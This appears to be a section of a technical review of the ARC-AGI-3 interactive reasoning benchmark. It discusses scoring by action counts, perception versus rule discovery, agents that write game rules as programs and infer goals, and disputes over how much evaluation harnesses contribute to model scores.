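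Clark compares the 20% success rate in tier 7 with a human score of 100%, and guesses that AI will match people on the benchmark by the middle of 2027. But the human score again combines different players. Each game had at least one player who won it on a first attempt. Many of the players came from universities and puzzle-solving communities, and some played a single game for more than an hour. The researchers used these results only to confirm that people can win the games.

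### Does counting actions punish useful experiments?

ARC Prize counts actions because an agent that tries everything may eventually win without understanding the game. StochasticGoose, for example, takes thousands of actions per level. Learning from fewer actions is also useful in the real world, where actions can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

Battleday and colleagues want to measure how well a player can set up informative situations that don't lead directly to the goal. Every such experiment lowers the player's RHAE score, so an agent that already suspects the right answer may score higher by guessing than by checking.

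RHAE doesn't penalise all experiments equally, though, because later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and the baseline is 7 actions on both the first and the last. An agent that takes 14 actions on the first level loses 0.75 × 1/15, or 5 percentage points. If what it learns lets it finish the last level in 7 actions instead of 14, it gains 0.75 × 5/15, or 25 points. An experiment therefore raises the overall score if it saves enough actions later. Checking a rule that never matters again lowers the score, as does a long investigation on the final level.

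*Explore Before You Solve*, from May 2026, defends this way of scoring. It describes RHAE as a price on the trade-off between speed, meaning few actions, and depth, meaning the information an agent gains from each exploratory action. In its simplest example, one of two rules is true, each with a probability of one half. An agent can spend one action to find out which, then win in k more actions. Or it can guess, which takes k actions if it is right and M if it is wrong. The expected totals are:

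- test first: 1 + k;
- guess: (k + M)/2.

With k = 5 and M = 100, testing takes 6 actions and guessing takes 52.5 on average. Testing is better whenever M is greater than k + 2. If a wrong guess adds only one action compared with a right one, guessing is better, and an agent that tests first loses points.

The example shows that counting actions can encourage experiments, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The paper's general argument assumes that the trade-off has a particular shape, which it proves only for a limited class of games. The example doesn't really involve a trade-off, because testing gives the agent more information and also saves actions. DiG-bench's objection concerns experiments that teach the player something but use more actions than they save.

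The test results suggest that whether an agent finds the rules matters more than how many extra actions it takes. On DiG-bench levels that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and people completed, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games, so its step count on the levels it completed was no guide to how often it failed elsewhere.

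ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could win. Action counts still show differences that a list of wins would miss. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the scoring cap hides much of this advantage in the final score, as momom2 complains, so action counts need to be reported separately.

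### Is ARC-AGI-3 a test of perception?

A person sees an ARC-AGI-3 grid as coloured shapes, but a language model may receive it as a sequence of 4,096 numbers, in which a cell and the one directly below it are 64 places apart. A model that fails may not have worked out what the objects do because it could not find them.

Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, but the medians were 24 and 23. The researchers conclude that some of the original games' difficulty probably comes from seeing and spatial reasoning.

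Translating the puzzles from pictures into short strings may have removed more than the visual difficulty. Some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relationships, so the researchers couldn't reproduce their logic exactly. The designer also has to choose which objects get a symbol, so the player can see from the symbols what to pay attention to.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave the same model an original game and changed only how the game was presented. The table shows how many actions Gemini 3.1 Pro used on the first level of ls20, where the human baseline is about 10.

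| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Grid as numbers | 200–300, without winning |
| Picture | 12–24 |
| Picture and description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

Numbers and a picture gave very different results, but Banwait ran only one trial on one level. The final improvement came from running code rather than from seeing the game better.

In another test, the model failed a harder level of ls20 when given only screenshots. It won in six actions after Banwait added a description of the objects' roles, the game's mechanics and how its parts fit together. Banwait treats this as evidence that perception had been the problem, but the description also gave the model the rules, so the result fits DiG-bench's explanation equally well.

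The same difficulty affects Banwait's largest test, in which an agent called Sarbloh played all 25 public games. It lost 40.6 points out of 100, and 72% of the loss came from levels it never completed. Banwait blames "perceptual misinduction", defined as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. This definition covers both failing to recognise a square, which is a problem of perception, and not knowing what the square does, which is a failure to find a rule.

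Sarbloh uses a program that analyses each picture and gives the model a description of the objects and how they relate. If perception were the main obstacle, this description should help a lot. The agent scored 59.4% without it and 63.5% with it, but other settings also differed between the two runs.

The briefing program's results show that a player can see every cell correctly and still have to press a button to find out which square moves. On 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop it, the program converted every screenshot to the correct grid. But when it guessed from the first frame which object the player controlled, it was right in only 6 of 14 games. It correctly predicted what the buttons did in 1 of 16.

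ARC Prize denies in *ARC-AGI-3* that perception limits leading models. It mainly cites Opus 4.6's scores on a version of the game tr87, which were 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, even though the game sent its frames in the same format both times. On the game bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The tr87 result shows that the model could win using that format, but reading the grid may still have been hard. The Duke harness let the model write code to search and transform earlier frames, and that code may have solved a perception problem that the model couldn't solve alone.

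The evidence suggests that presenting a game as a raw grid of numbers can make it harder, but not that perception is the main reason agents fail. Repeating DiG-bench's check on ARC-AGI-3 would help to separate failures of perception from failures to find the rules. If a model were given the written rules of many games but still received the original grids, its remaining failures would have to come from perception or planning.

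## Writing the rules as a program and inferring the goal

Gemini 3.1 Pro won almost every DiG-bench game once researchers gave it the rules in writing. An agent that has no written rules can try to write them itself, as a program that predicts what the screen will show after each action. Systems that work this way repeat five steps:

1. Describe the screen as objects, such as a player in cell 1 and a red square in cell 4.
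2. Write a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action.
3. Run the program on every recorded transition. A transition consists of a screen, the action the agent took there and the screen that followed.
4. If a prediction is wrong, repair the program and run it on the whole record again.
5. Search inside the program for a plan, and carry out the plan in the real game until it ends or a prediction fails.

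A neural world model such as MuZero's stores what it has learned in its weights, where errors are hard to find. If the world model is a program instead, people can read it, and an error about the game may be a single wrong line.

### Two programs for one red square

In the key-and-door game, the newcomer's first eight presses were C, B, B, B, A, A, A and B. By then the yellow square was gone and the blue one was back in cell 1. This program reproduces all eight results:

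```
def step(screen, button):
    here = screen.index("blue")
    there = here + {"A": -1, "B": 1, "C": 0}[button]
    if there < 0:
        return screen
    if screen[there] == "red":
        return screen
    new = list(screen)
    new[here] = "black"
    new[there] = "blue"
    return new
```

The program treats red as a wall. Its rule for the left edge is a guess, because the newcomer has never pressed A in cell 0. A rival program treats red as a door and differs only in what happens there:

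```
    if screen[there] == "red":
        return screen if "yellow" in screen else "level ends"
```

The door program also reproduces all eight results, because yellow was still on the screen when the newcomer first pushed against red. A computer can help choose between the two programs by running both from the current screen and looking for the shortest series of presses for which they produce different results.

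| Next press | Wall program | Door program | Real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Blue in cell 2 | Blue in cell 2 | Blue in cell 2 |
| B | Blue in cell 3 | Blue in cell 3 | Blue in cell 3 |
| B | No change | Level ends | Level ends |

The last press rules out the wall program but doesn't prove the door program. A program in which red opens on the second push, with or without a key, would also fit all eleven presses. The player could test that rule on the next level by pushing red twice before fetching the yellow square.

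A program that stored the eleven transitions in a list and looked up each answer would pass every check but could not predict anything new. Agents therefore need to prefer short, general rules that also fit the record. Rodionov's agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) checks its program against the record, then rewrites it in simpler terms. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

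### Theory-based reinforcement learning

Before language models could write reliable code, researchers had agents choose among programs in a small, specialised language. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes one such agent, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent (EMPA). EMPA starts with assumptions that people bring to a new game, such as that the world consists of objects and that objects affect each other by touching. It then works out a theory of the particular game.

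EMPA expresses its theories in the Video Game Description Language. A description lists the types of object and how they move, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game. For the key-and-door game, one rule could be that the door pushes the player back unless the player holds at least one key. EMPA considers only win conditions in which the number of objects of some type reaches zero. Even so, with ten types of object the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games.

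To choose among descriptions, EMPA uses Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ),

where θ is a description, s is the series of game states so far and a is the series of actions. EMPA considers all descriptions equally likely at the start, so it favours whichever makes the observed states most probable. The wall program gives the newcomer's last press a probability of zero, which rules it out.

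Before EMPA has inferred how to win, it plans routes that make two types of object touch if it hasn't yet observed them touching. In the key-and-door game, it would walk to the yellow square and to the red one because it hasn't learned what either does. It can therefore plan an experiment that takes many steps, which an agent exploring at random would complete only by chance.

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games with four to six levels each, and recruited 300 people for comparison. Twenty people played each game. They knew only which keys they could use and that they should try to work out how the game worked. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied from person to person, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

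κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

Someone who completes all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. Someone who completes two levels in 500 steps scores 0.4 × 2/500 = 0.0016.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's in about two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. In a version of Zelda where the exit opens only for a player with a key, people and EMPA could finish within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

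Much of this advantage comes from the knowledge researchers built into EMPA. It received a list of objects, their positions and their collisions, while Double DQN had to learn what mattered on the screen. The games were also written in the same language as EMPA's theories. Tsividis and colleagues say they included Double DQN to show how much built-in knowledge can help, not as a rival account of human learning. They leave open whether EMPA's approach would work in a world that is hard to describe in its language.

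### From a game language to Python

With language models, the rules no longer have to be written in a special language. WorldCoder, from 2024, has a language model write a game's dynamics and rewards in Python and repair the code when it fails to match experience. As Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Twin*, WorldCoder also prefers optimistic programs, which fit the record and predict that a reward can be reached. After the newcomer's eighth press, the wall program and the door program fit equally well, but only the door program includes a way to win. WorldCoder would therefore act on the door program, and three presses would be enough to show whether it was right.

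PoE-World, from 2025, combines many small programs, or "experts", into one probabilistic prediction. Suppose one expert encodes the rule that B usually moves blue to the right, and gives that move a probability of 0.9 and staying put 0.1. Another encodes the rule that red usually blocks the way, and gives the same two outcomes 0.02 and 0.98. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.018 and 0.098, or 0.16 and 0.84 after rescaling to add up to 1. When a new kind of object appears, the agent can add an expert for it without rewriting the others.

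*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems typically start with a ready-made description of the game's objects. The systems also use the language model to write and revise code within a fixed procedure, so the model doesn't decide what to investigate.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 work on code world models for general game playing, the agent is given the rules and does not have to discover them. A language model translates a description of the rules into a program that a search algorithm can use. The general game playing competitions also give agents the rules, but in a formal language rather than an ordinary one.

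### Schema

Schema is a harness in which a language model discovers a game's objects, dynamics and goal while playing. Its program combines state grounding, which turns the raw grid into objects with properties and relations, with transition rules, which describe how these change. Its developers call the search for the rules "mechanism discovery".

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses a small example to show why grounding matters. When the player is in column 2, pressing right changes the player's column, x(p), to 3, or leaves it at 2 if a wall blocks the move. The single rule "add 1 unless a wall is in the way" covers every cell. Without the idea of a player, a program would have to describe the same movement as thousands of separate colour changes.

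A Schema program computes

(predicted observation, new memory) = P(memory, observation, action).

The memory holds facts that the current screen doesn't show. The language model can edit the program, test it against the record, use it to search for a plan, and commit to a series of actions, in any order. While a plan runs, the harness compares each new screen with the program's prediction and cancels the remaining actions at the first difference.

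In the game ls20, for instance, the program predicted that a carried key would stay orange, but the key turned blue, so the program explained only 138 of the 139 transitions. The model added a rule for the tile that changes colours, and the revised program explained all 139. A search inside the program then found a 15-step route to the end of the level.

The table compares Schema with the ordinary coding tools Claude Code and Codex on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The scores use RHAE, a metric that rewards completing levels in few actions.

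| Model | Ordinary coding tool | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |

With Fable 5, Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The models' training data ended before the games came out, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions. But anyone designing a harness can study the public games, and Zeng and colleagues report no results on the private ones.

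### The rerun rule behind the first 99%

Schema's developers had announced a score of 98.98% for an earlier release, but that score combined results from two models. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 in a game, Fable 5 played that game as well, and the developers kept the higher score.

A rule like this can only raise the result, because it allows a second attempt at the worst games and never replaces a good score with a bad one. In the later paper, for example, Opus 4.8 scored below 80 in six games, and replacing those scores with Fable 5's would raise its average from 86.1% to 96.8%. The paper's 99.2% doesn't depend on the rule, since it comes from Fable 5 alone.

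By November 2026, models from three companies had reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra wrote symbolic models of the games in its own notes.

### Which parts of Schema matter

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%.

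| Change | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in prose, not code | 58.8% | In cn04, the agent took 1,219 actions to fit some changing shapes together, compared with 279 for the full system |
| No tests against the record | 62.3% | In ar25, a repair for level 3 cut correct predictions for level 1 from 16 of 16 to 1 of 16 |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% | In ls20, an agent with a program that fit all 252 transitions worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65 |
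| No checks while carrying out a plan | 52.4% | In ls20, the agent relied on a refuelling station that it had already used up, and ran out of energy |

The last agent had planned 43 actions. The first one showed that the station disappears after use, but the agent continued with the other 42. A correct record of the past can't prevent this sort of mistake, because the agent had never tried to use a station twice.

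The tests cover only one model and ten games, so they can't rank the parts reliably, but every change lowered the score by at least ten points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a related failure in which models without such a harness noticed a real effect of an action but built a false theory of the game around it.

Schema also helped on DiG-bench. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on the 21 public games. At medium reasoning effort, it won an average of 8.7 games in the basic harness and 19.3 in Schema. At maximum effort, the averages were 18.0 and 20.3, so Schema helped much less when the model reasoned more.

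One of these games has a hidden rule about strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The player can ask whether a string fits the rule before taking a quiz in which each mistake costs a life. On the third level, Schema's program went through three versions:

- After the game accepted "a", the program required a string to end in a. The game then rejected "ba".
- The next version required a string to start and end in a. The game then accepted "ac".
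- The third version required more a's than b's. The game accepted "baa" and "cad" and rejected "abba", as the program predicted.

The model answered all eight quiz questions correctly. With the basic harness at the same effort, it never got past level 5 of this game in three attempts, while Schema completed all eight levels.

### Rules in ordinary language

An agent can also write its rules as sentences. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) describe an agent that uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to keep a rulebook and a playbook of advice. During a game, the model predicts in words what each action would do, judges how promising the result would be and picks an action. Between games, it reads the record of its play and revises both texts, updating the rules every five games.

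Reinforcement learning also adjusts the language model's weights to make successful reasoning more likely, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. In Schema, by contrast, the model's weights stay fixed and only its program and notes change.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent on three puzzles, giving it the list of actions but not the rules. Its success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and 97% in Frozen Lake (crossing ice with holes in it). Without the step in which the agent works out the rules, its results in Minesweeper stayed low.

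The same model without training won only 26% of Minesweeper games when given the correct rules. The trained agent had also practised and received rewards, so this comparison doesn't show that rules the agent finds for itself are better than correct ones. All three puzzles are well known, so the model's original training data may have included text about them.

Sentences can express vague or partial knowledge that is awkward to program, such as "the red square seems to matter later". But a computer can't run a sentence on a thousand old transitions and list the wrong predictions, so the language model has to check whether the rule fits, and it may repeat the mistake it made when writing the rule.

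Prose notes also take up more room than code. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Schema's program had 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions, while a version that kept prose notes had 6,133. Schema worked out early that the player slides across ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used the same code to plan a 38-step route in an unfamiliar room, and every prediction was correct.

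### Testing a goal before winning

Even a perfect program for the game's dynamics doesn't specify the goal. The agent can check a prediction about the dynamics after every action, but it can confirm what counts as winning only by completing a level. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent doesn't see the winning screen because the game replaces it with the next level.

Twin (Skoutnev and colleagues, August 2026) treats the dynamics and the goal as separate problems. One function in its program predicts the next grid, and another, the goal predicate, returns true if a grid completes the level and false otherwise. At first the goal predicate returns false for every grid. The harness blocks every real action until the program reproduces the recorded transitions.

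When Twin's program fits the observed dynamics but the planner has no goal, Twin uses the program to search for screens that look like progress. It looks for a colour that disappears, a new colour, a burst of changes in a small area or a change to more than a quarter of the grid. If it finds none of these, it uses the reachable screen that differs most from the current one. The language model writes a goal predicate that describes the most promising candidate. Twin discards the predicate if it is true of any recorded screen, since none of those screens ended the level.

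Suppose Twin has made the newcomer's first six presses, so that blue is back in cell 1 and yellow is still in cell 0. It could consider three goals:

| Possible goal | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue stands next to red | None needed; this happened after the third press | Rejected |
| No yellow on the screen | Press A; yellow disappears but the level continues | Rejected |
| Blue enters the red square | Press B four times; the level ends | Confirmed |

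If Twin reaches the predicted screen exactly and the level continues, it never tries that candidate goal again. If a prediction fails on the way there, Twin repairs the dynamics but keeps the goal, because it hasn't tested the goal yet. Rejecting a goal after one test is safe only if the screen shows everything that affects whether the level ends. If a level ended only when the player reached a place after a hidden countdown, Twin would reject the correct place if it arrived too early.

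A confirmed goal can still be too narrow or too broad. The last press in the example fits both "blue enters the red square" and "no red is left". A level with two red squares could distinguish the two goals. In the game ft09, Twin's first successful predicate described one finished board. When the next level appeared, the predicate was already true before the puzzle was solved, so the language model rewrote it as a general condition on the tiles.

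### How well Twin finds goals

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin scored 93.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It completed 23 of the 25 games and 179 of the 183 levels, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 158 of those levels. The same model in Codex, without Twin's harness, scored 61.1% and completed 13 games. Skoutnev and colleagues removed the whole harness, so this comparison doesn't show how much the goal search contributed. Schema, which has no separate procedure for proposing goals, scored 96.7% with the same model.

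Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 (87%) of the 179 levels it completed. But Twin often had earlier wins to learn from, because the program and the model's notes carry over from one level to the next. Only 25 of the levels were the first in their game, so at least 131 of the correct guesses came on later levels.

A stricter test counts every time the goal predicate predicted that the next action would complete a level. It made this prediction 646 times and was right 138 times, or 21%. It also missed 41 of the 179 level completions. In the game tn36, it predicted a completion 96 times and was right 7 times, once for each level.

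Twin had far less evidence about goals than about dynamics, which probably explains much of why it learned the goals less well. Over all 25 games, it had 11,557 actions from which to learn the dynamics and 179 completed levels from which to learn the goals, or about 65 actions for each completed level. In the game sp80, its program predicted 92% of screens exactly, but Twin spent 928 actions on the final level without finding out how to win.

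Testing goals one by one can also take more actions than trial and error. In sc25, a hidden countdown forced Twin to test each possible order of actions in the real game. Twin used 647 actions on the fourth level and never completed it. Codex without the harness got two levels further.

### Inferring the goal from a skilled player

Watching someone play well can also give an agent evidence about the game's goal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed good behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour.

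Suppose the player follows a policy π. For a candidate reward, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following π. The reward explains the behaviour if

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

for every state s and action a. In other words, the player could never do better by choosing differently. To calculate Q, the agent needs to know the dynamics or be able to try actions out, so this method complements the programs described above.

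Many rewards pass the test. Suppose an observer watches an expert press A once and B four times in the key-and-door game:

| Possible reward | Why the five presses fit |
|---|---|
| 1 for entering the door with the key | They get the reward as early as possible |
| −1 for every press | They end the penalties as early as possible |
| 1 for picking up the key and nothing else | The first press gets the reward, and the others make no difference |
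| 0 for everything | Every way of playing is equally good |

The last row is a problem in every game, since a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Watching a player choose the best actions also can't reveal the scale of the rewards or any potential-based shaping, since neither affects the best policy. Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the player's choices better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalize large rewards. This rules out the zero reward in most cases, but the preference doesn't prove what the player wants.

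Other situations provide better evidence of a player's goal. If the door is open from the start, a player who wants only the key still goes left, while one who wants to leave goes right. If there is also a nearby hole that loses the game, a player trying to avoid the penalty for each press may jump in.

The basic method also assumes that the player is skilled. An observer who took the newcomer's eleven presses for expert play might conclude that the newcomer wanted to press C and then walk into a locked door.

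### Where writing programs breaks down

Requiring a program's predictions to match every observation exactly doesn't work when a game has random outcomes. Suppose button C turns a sixth square one of four colours at random. A program that always predicts green fails as soon as another colour appears, and changing it to fit each new result only makes it memorise past results.

A program can account for chance events by predicting probabilities. A program that gives each colour a probability of 1/4 gives ten recorded presses a combined probability of (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. A program that just lists the ten recorded colours gives them a probability of 1, so the agent must also favour simple programs or test them on new presses. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer rules as programs in a complex and dangerous environment with chance events.

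Hidden state causes a different failure. If the key-and-door game never showed the yellow square, pressing B in cell 3 would sometimes open the door and sometimes do nothing, even though the screen looked the same both times. Twin's method assumes that the current screen is enough to predict the next one, so it has no general way to handle this. Schema's program could record whether the player has visited cell 0, but the language model would first have to generate the hypothesis that the visit matters.

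Twin can cope with hidden areas that don't change. In bp35, the screen shows only part of a tall map and scrolls as the player moves. Twin stored each new strip after seeing it once, 56 in all, and completed all nine levels. It still couldn't predict what was in places it hadn't visited, and usually defaulted to empty sky.

Continuous motion makes it unclear what counts as a mismatch between the program and the game. Two coloured grids are either identical or not, but if the program puts a ball at 3.47 and the game puts it at 3.48, someone has to set a tolerance for the difference. An agent with too strict a tolerance keeps repairing a good program because of rounding errors, while one with too loose a tolerance may accept a program whose small errors add up and make it miss the ball a second later.

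A program can reproduce recorded transitions and still mispredict new ones, even in the deterministic grid games that suit this method best. Skoutnev and colleagues tested Twin's finished programs on 20,790 combinations of screen and action that the agent had never tried. The programs had reproduced 99.4% of recorded transitions, but they predicted only 70.1% of the new ones exactly. Accuracy on the new transitions ranged from 98.8% in tu93 to 9.9% in wa30, where the program had reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions.

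Some of these errors are harmless. In cd82, the program got 43% of the new screens wrong, mostly because of a progress bar along the bottom edge. In wa30, the errors were spread across the playing area, but Twin still completed all nine levels in 724 actions, compared with 1,843 for the human baseline. Twin stopped each plan at the first wrong prediction, so its program had to be right about the next few steps or be repairable before the next attempt.

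## What language models remember and already know

Schema and Twin keep what they learn about a game in a program. A language model can also learn from a plain record of its own play, with no program and no change to its weights. How well this works depends on what information the harness keeps for the model between moves and on the model's prior knowledge of games.

### Learning by rereading

A language model continues the text it receives, known as its context. At each turn of a game, the harness sends the earlier screens, the model's actions and their results, followed by the current screen, and the model replies with its next action. Its weights hold nothing from this particular game, so if the harness sent only the current screen, the model would have no record of earlier turns. When a model learns from its context, researchers call this in-context learning.

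After the newcomer's first four presses in the key-and-door game, the record could look like this:

```
C: yellow blue black black red -> no change
B: yellow blue black black red -> yellow black blue black red
B: yellow black blue black red -> yellow black black blue red
B: yellow black black blue red -> no change
```

A model can infer from these four lines that B moves blue one cell to the right and that something stops it at red. A Q-learning agent that starts with a table of zeros would learn nothing from the same presses, because none of them earns a reward.

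Current models write private reasoning before they answer, and the record leaves it out. Suppose the model reasons that red is either a wall or a locked door, and plans to test this by pressing A three times to reach the yellow square, then B four times to go back and push against red. If the harness deletes this reasoning after the first press of A, the next text shows only that blue has moved away from red. The model has to think of the test again, and it may turn back instead. If the harness also deletes the oldest lines to save space, it eventually deletes the failed push against red, which was the reason for the test.

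### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had finished the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers studied its attempts and found that ARC Prize's official harness, as of July 2026, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most.

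The researchers ran the games again with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the record. Compaction summarises a conversation when it grows too long, so that its beginning isn't lost. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much text, since it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

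OpenAI reports a score only for the two settings together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It also covers only one model, on games that anyone can study. But ARC Prize later found an even larger gap between two harnesses on games it keeps private.

### Scores from March to December 2026

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts the context when a game runs long. By default, ARC Prize gives models no extra tools, such as the ability to run code.

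Most of the scores below are for the semi-private set, the 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Reported in 2026 | Model or team | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Official | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
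| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |
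| December | Tufa Labs | Its own, offline | Private contest set | 72.56% |

The March figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. ARC Prize's launch announcement gave 0.26%, and its April change to the scoring rules may explain the difference.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. In the results ARC Prize released on December 4, Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness. On ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the harness, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. Fable's score there is higher than its Standard score, presumably because it comes from the Provider Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows a similar gap between harnesses, with 97.5% in the Provider Adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness.

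Scores on the public and semi-private games are also hard to compare. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, while its launch report described the private ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### Astra's shorthand

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show what it loses when its earlier reasoning disappears.

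| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning before each move made up for part of the loss. It also saved money, because Astra needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. When the harness preserved the reasoning, extra effort made almost no difference. ARC Prize scores a single run, so the differences of a point or so in the Provider Adapter column may be chance.

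The notes that a model carries forward matter most when it can keep little else. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the state and planning moves. For the key-and-door game, such a note might read:

```
P=1 K=0 D=4
A: P-1   B: P+1
P=K -> has K
enter D only if has K
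```

Here P is the player's cell, K the key's and D the door's. The note takes up fewer than 80 characters, while a single ARC-AGI-3 screen takes up thousands. It still applies on the next level if someone changes the numbers in the first line. But Astra has to apply the rules itself, whereas in Schema and Twin a computer runs the rules against the record and finds the wrong predictions.

The Decoder reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. It also solved five games that no model had solved before.

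### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI's harness accounts for the last 37 points of Astra's 99.9%, though Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, and the reasoning it passes to the model is the model's own. The models also improved, and the best OpenAI score in ARC Prize's own harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, although ARC Prize may have adjusted that harness in between.

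François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepted OpenAI's two settings in July because OpenAI hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He told critics that using different settings for different companies might make the comparison unequal, but The Decoder quotes him as finding this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize follows the same principle by reporting separate scores for its two harnesses.

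Harnesses designed for the benchmark itself raise a different objection, because ARC Prize wants to measure a model's intelligence, not the intelligence of the people who built a system around it. The main example in *ARC-AGI-3* is the Duke University harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The Decoder describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, and concludes that hand-built strategies don't transfer.

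Two games are not much evidence for such a general conclusion, and later systems did well on all the public games. Schema scored about 99%, and NVIDIA's AVO scored 100%. But a fair test needs games that the harness's designers haven't seen, so these scores don't settle the question either.

ARC Prize's contest provides such a test. Entries must run offline, which rules out the large commercial models. At mid-year the leading entry was Tufa Labs' The Duck, in which the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B plays by writing and running Python code. The model can view the screen as a picture or as text, or zoom in on part of it. The Duck keeps its instructions and recent history and drops its oldest messages, much like the official harness that OpenAI criticised. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that the model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. The third-place team built a framework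 that could generate several possible actions and choose among them, but its best-scoring run used neither feature.

By December, Tufa Labs had won the contest with 72.56%. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but the two played different private games, and entries such as The Duck can execute code, an advantage the Standard harness doesn't offer. The result shows that a general-purpose harness can work on unseen games, but it is not evidence for harnesses that contain a strategy for one particular game.

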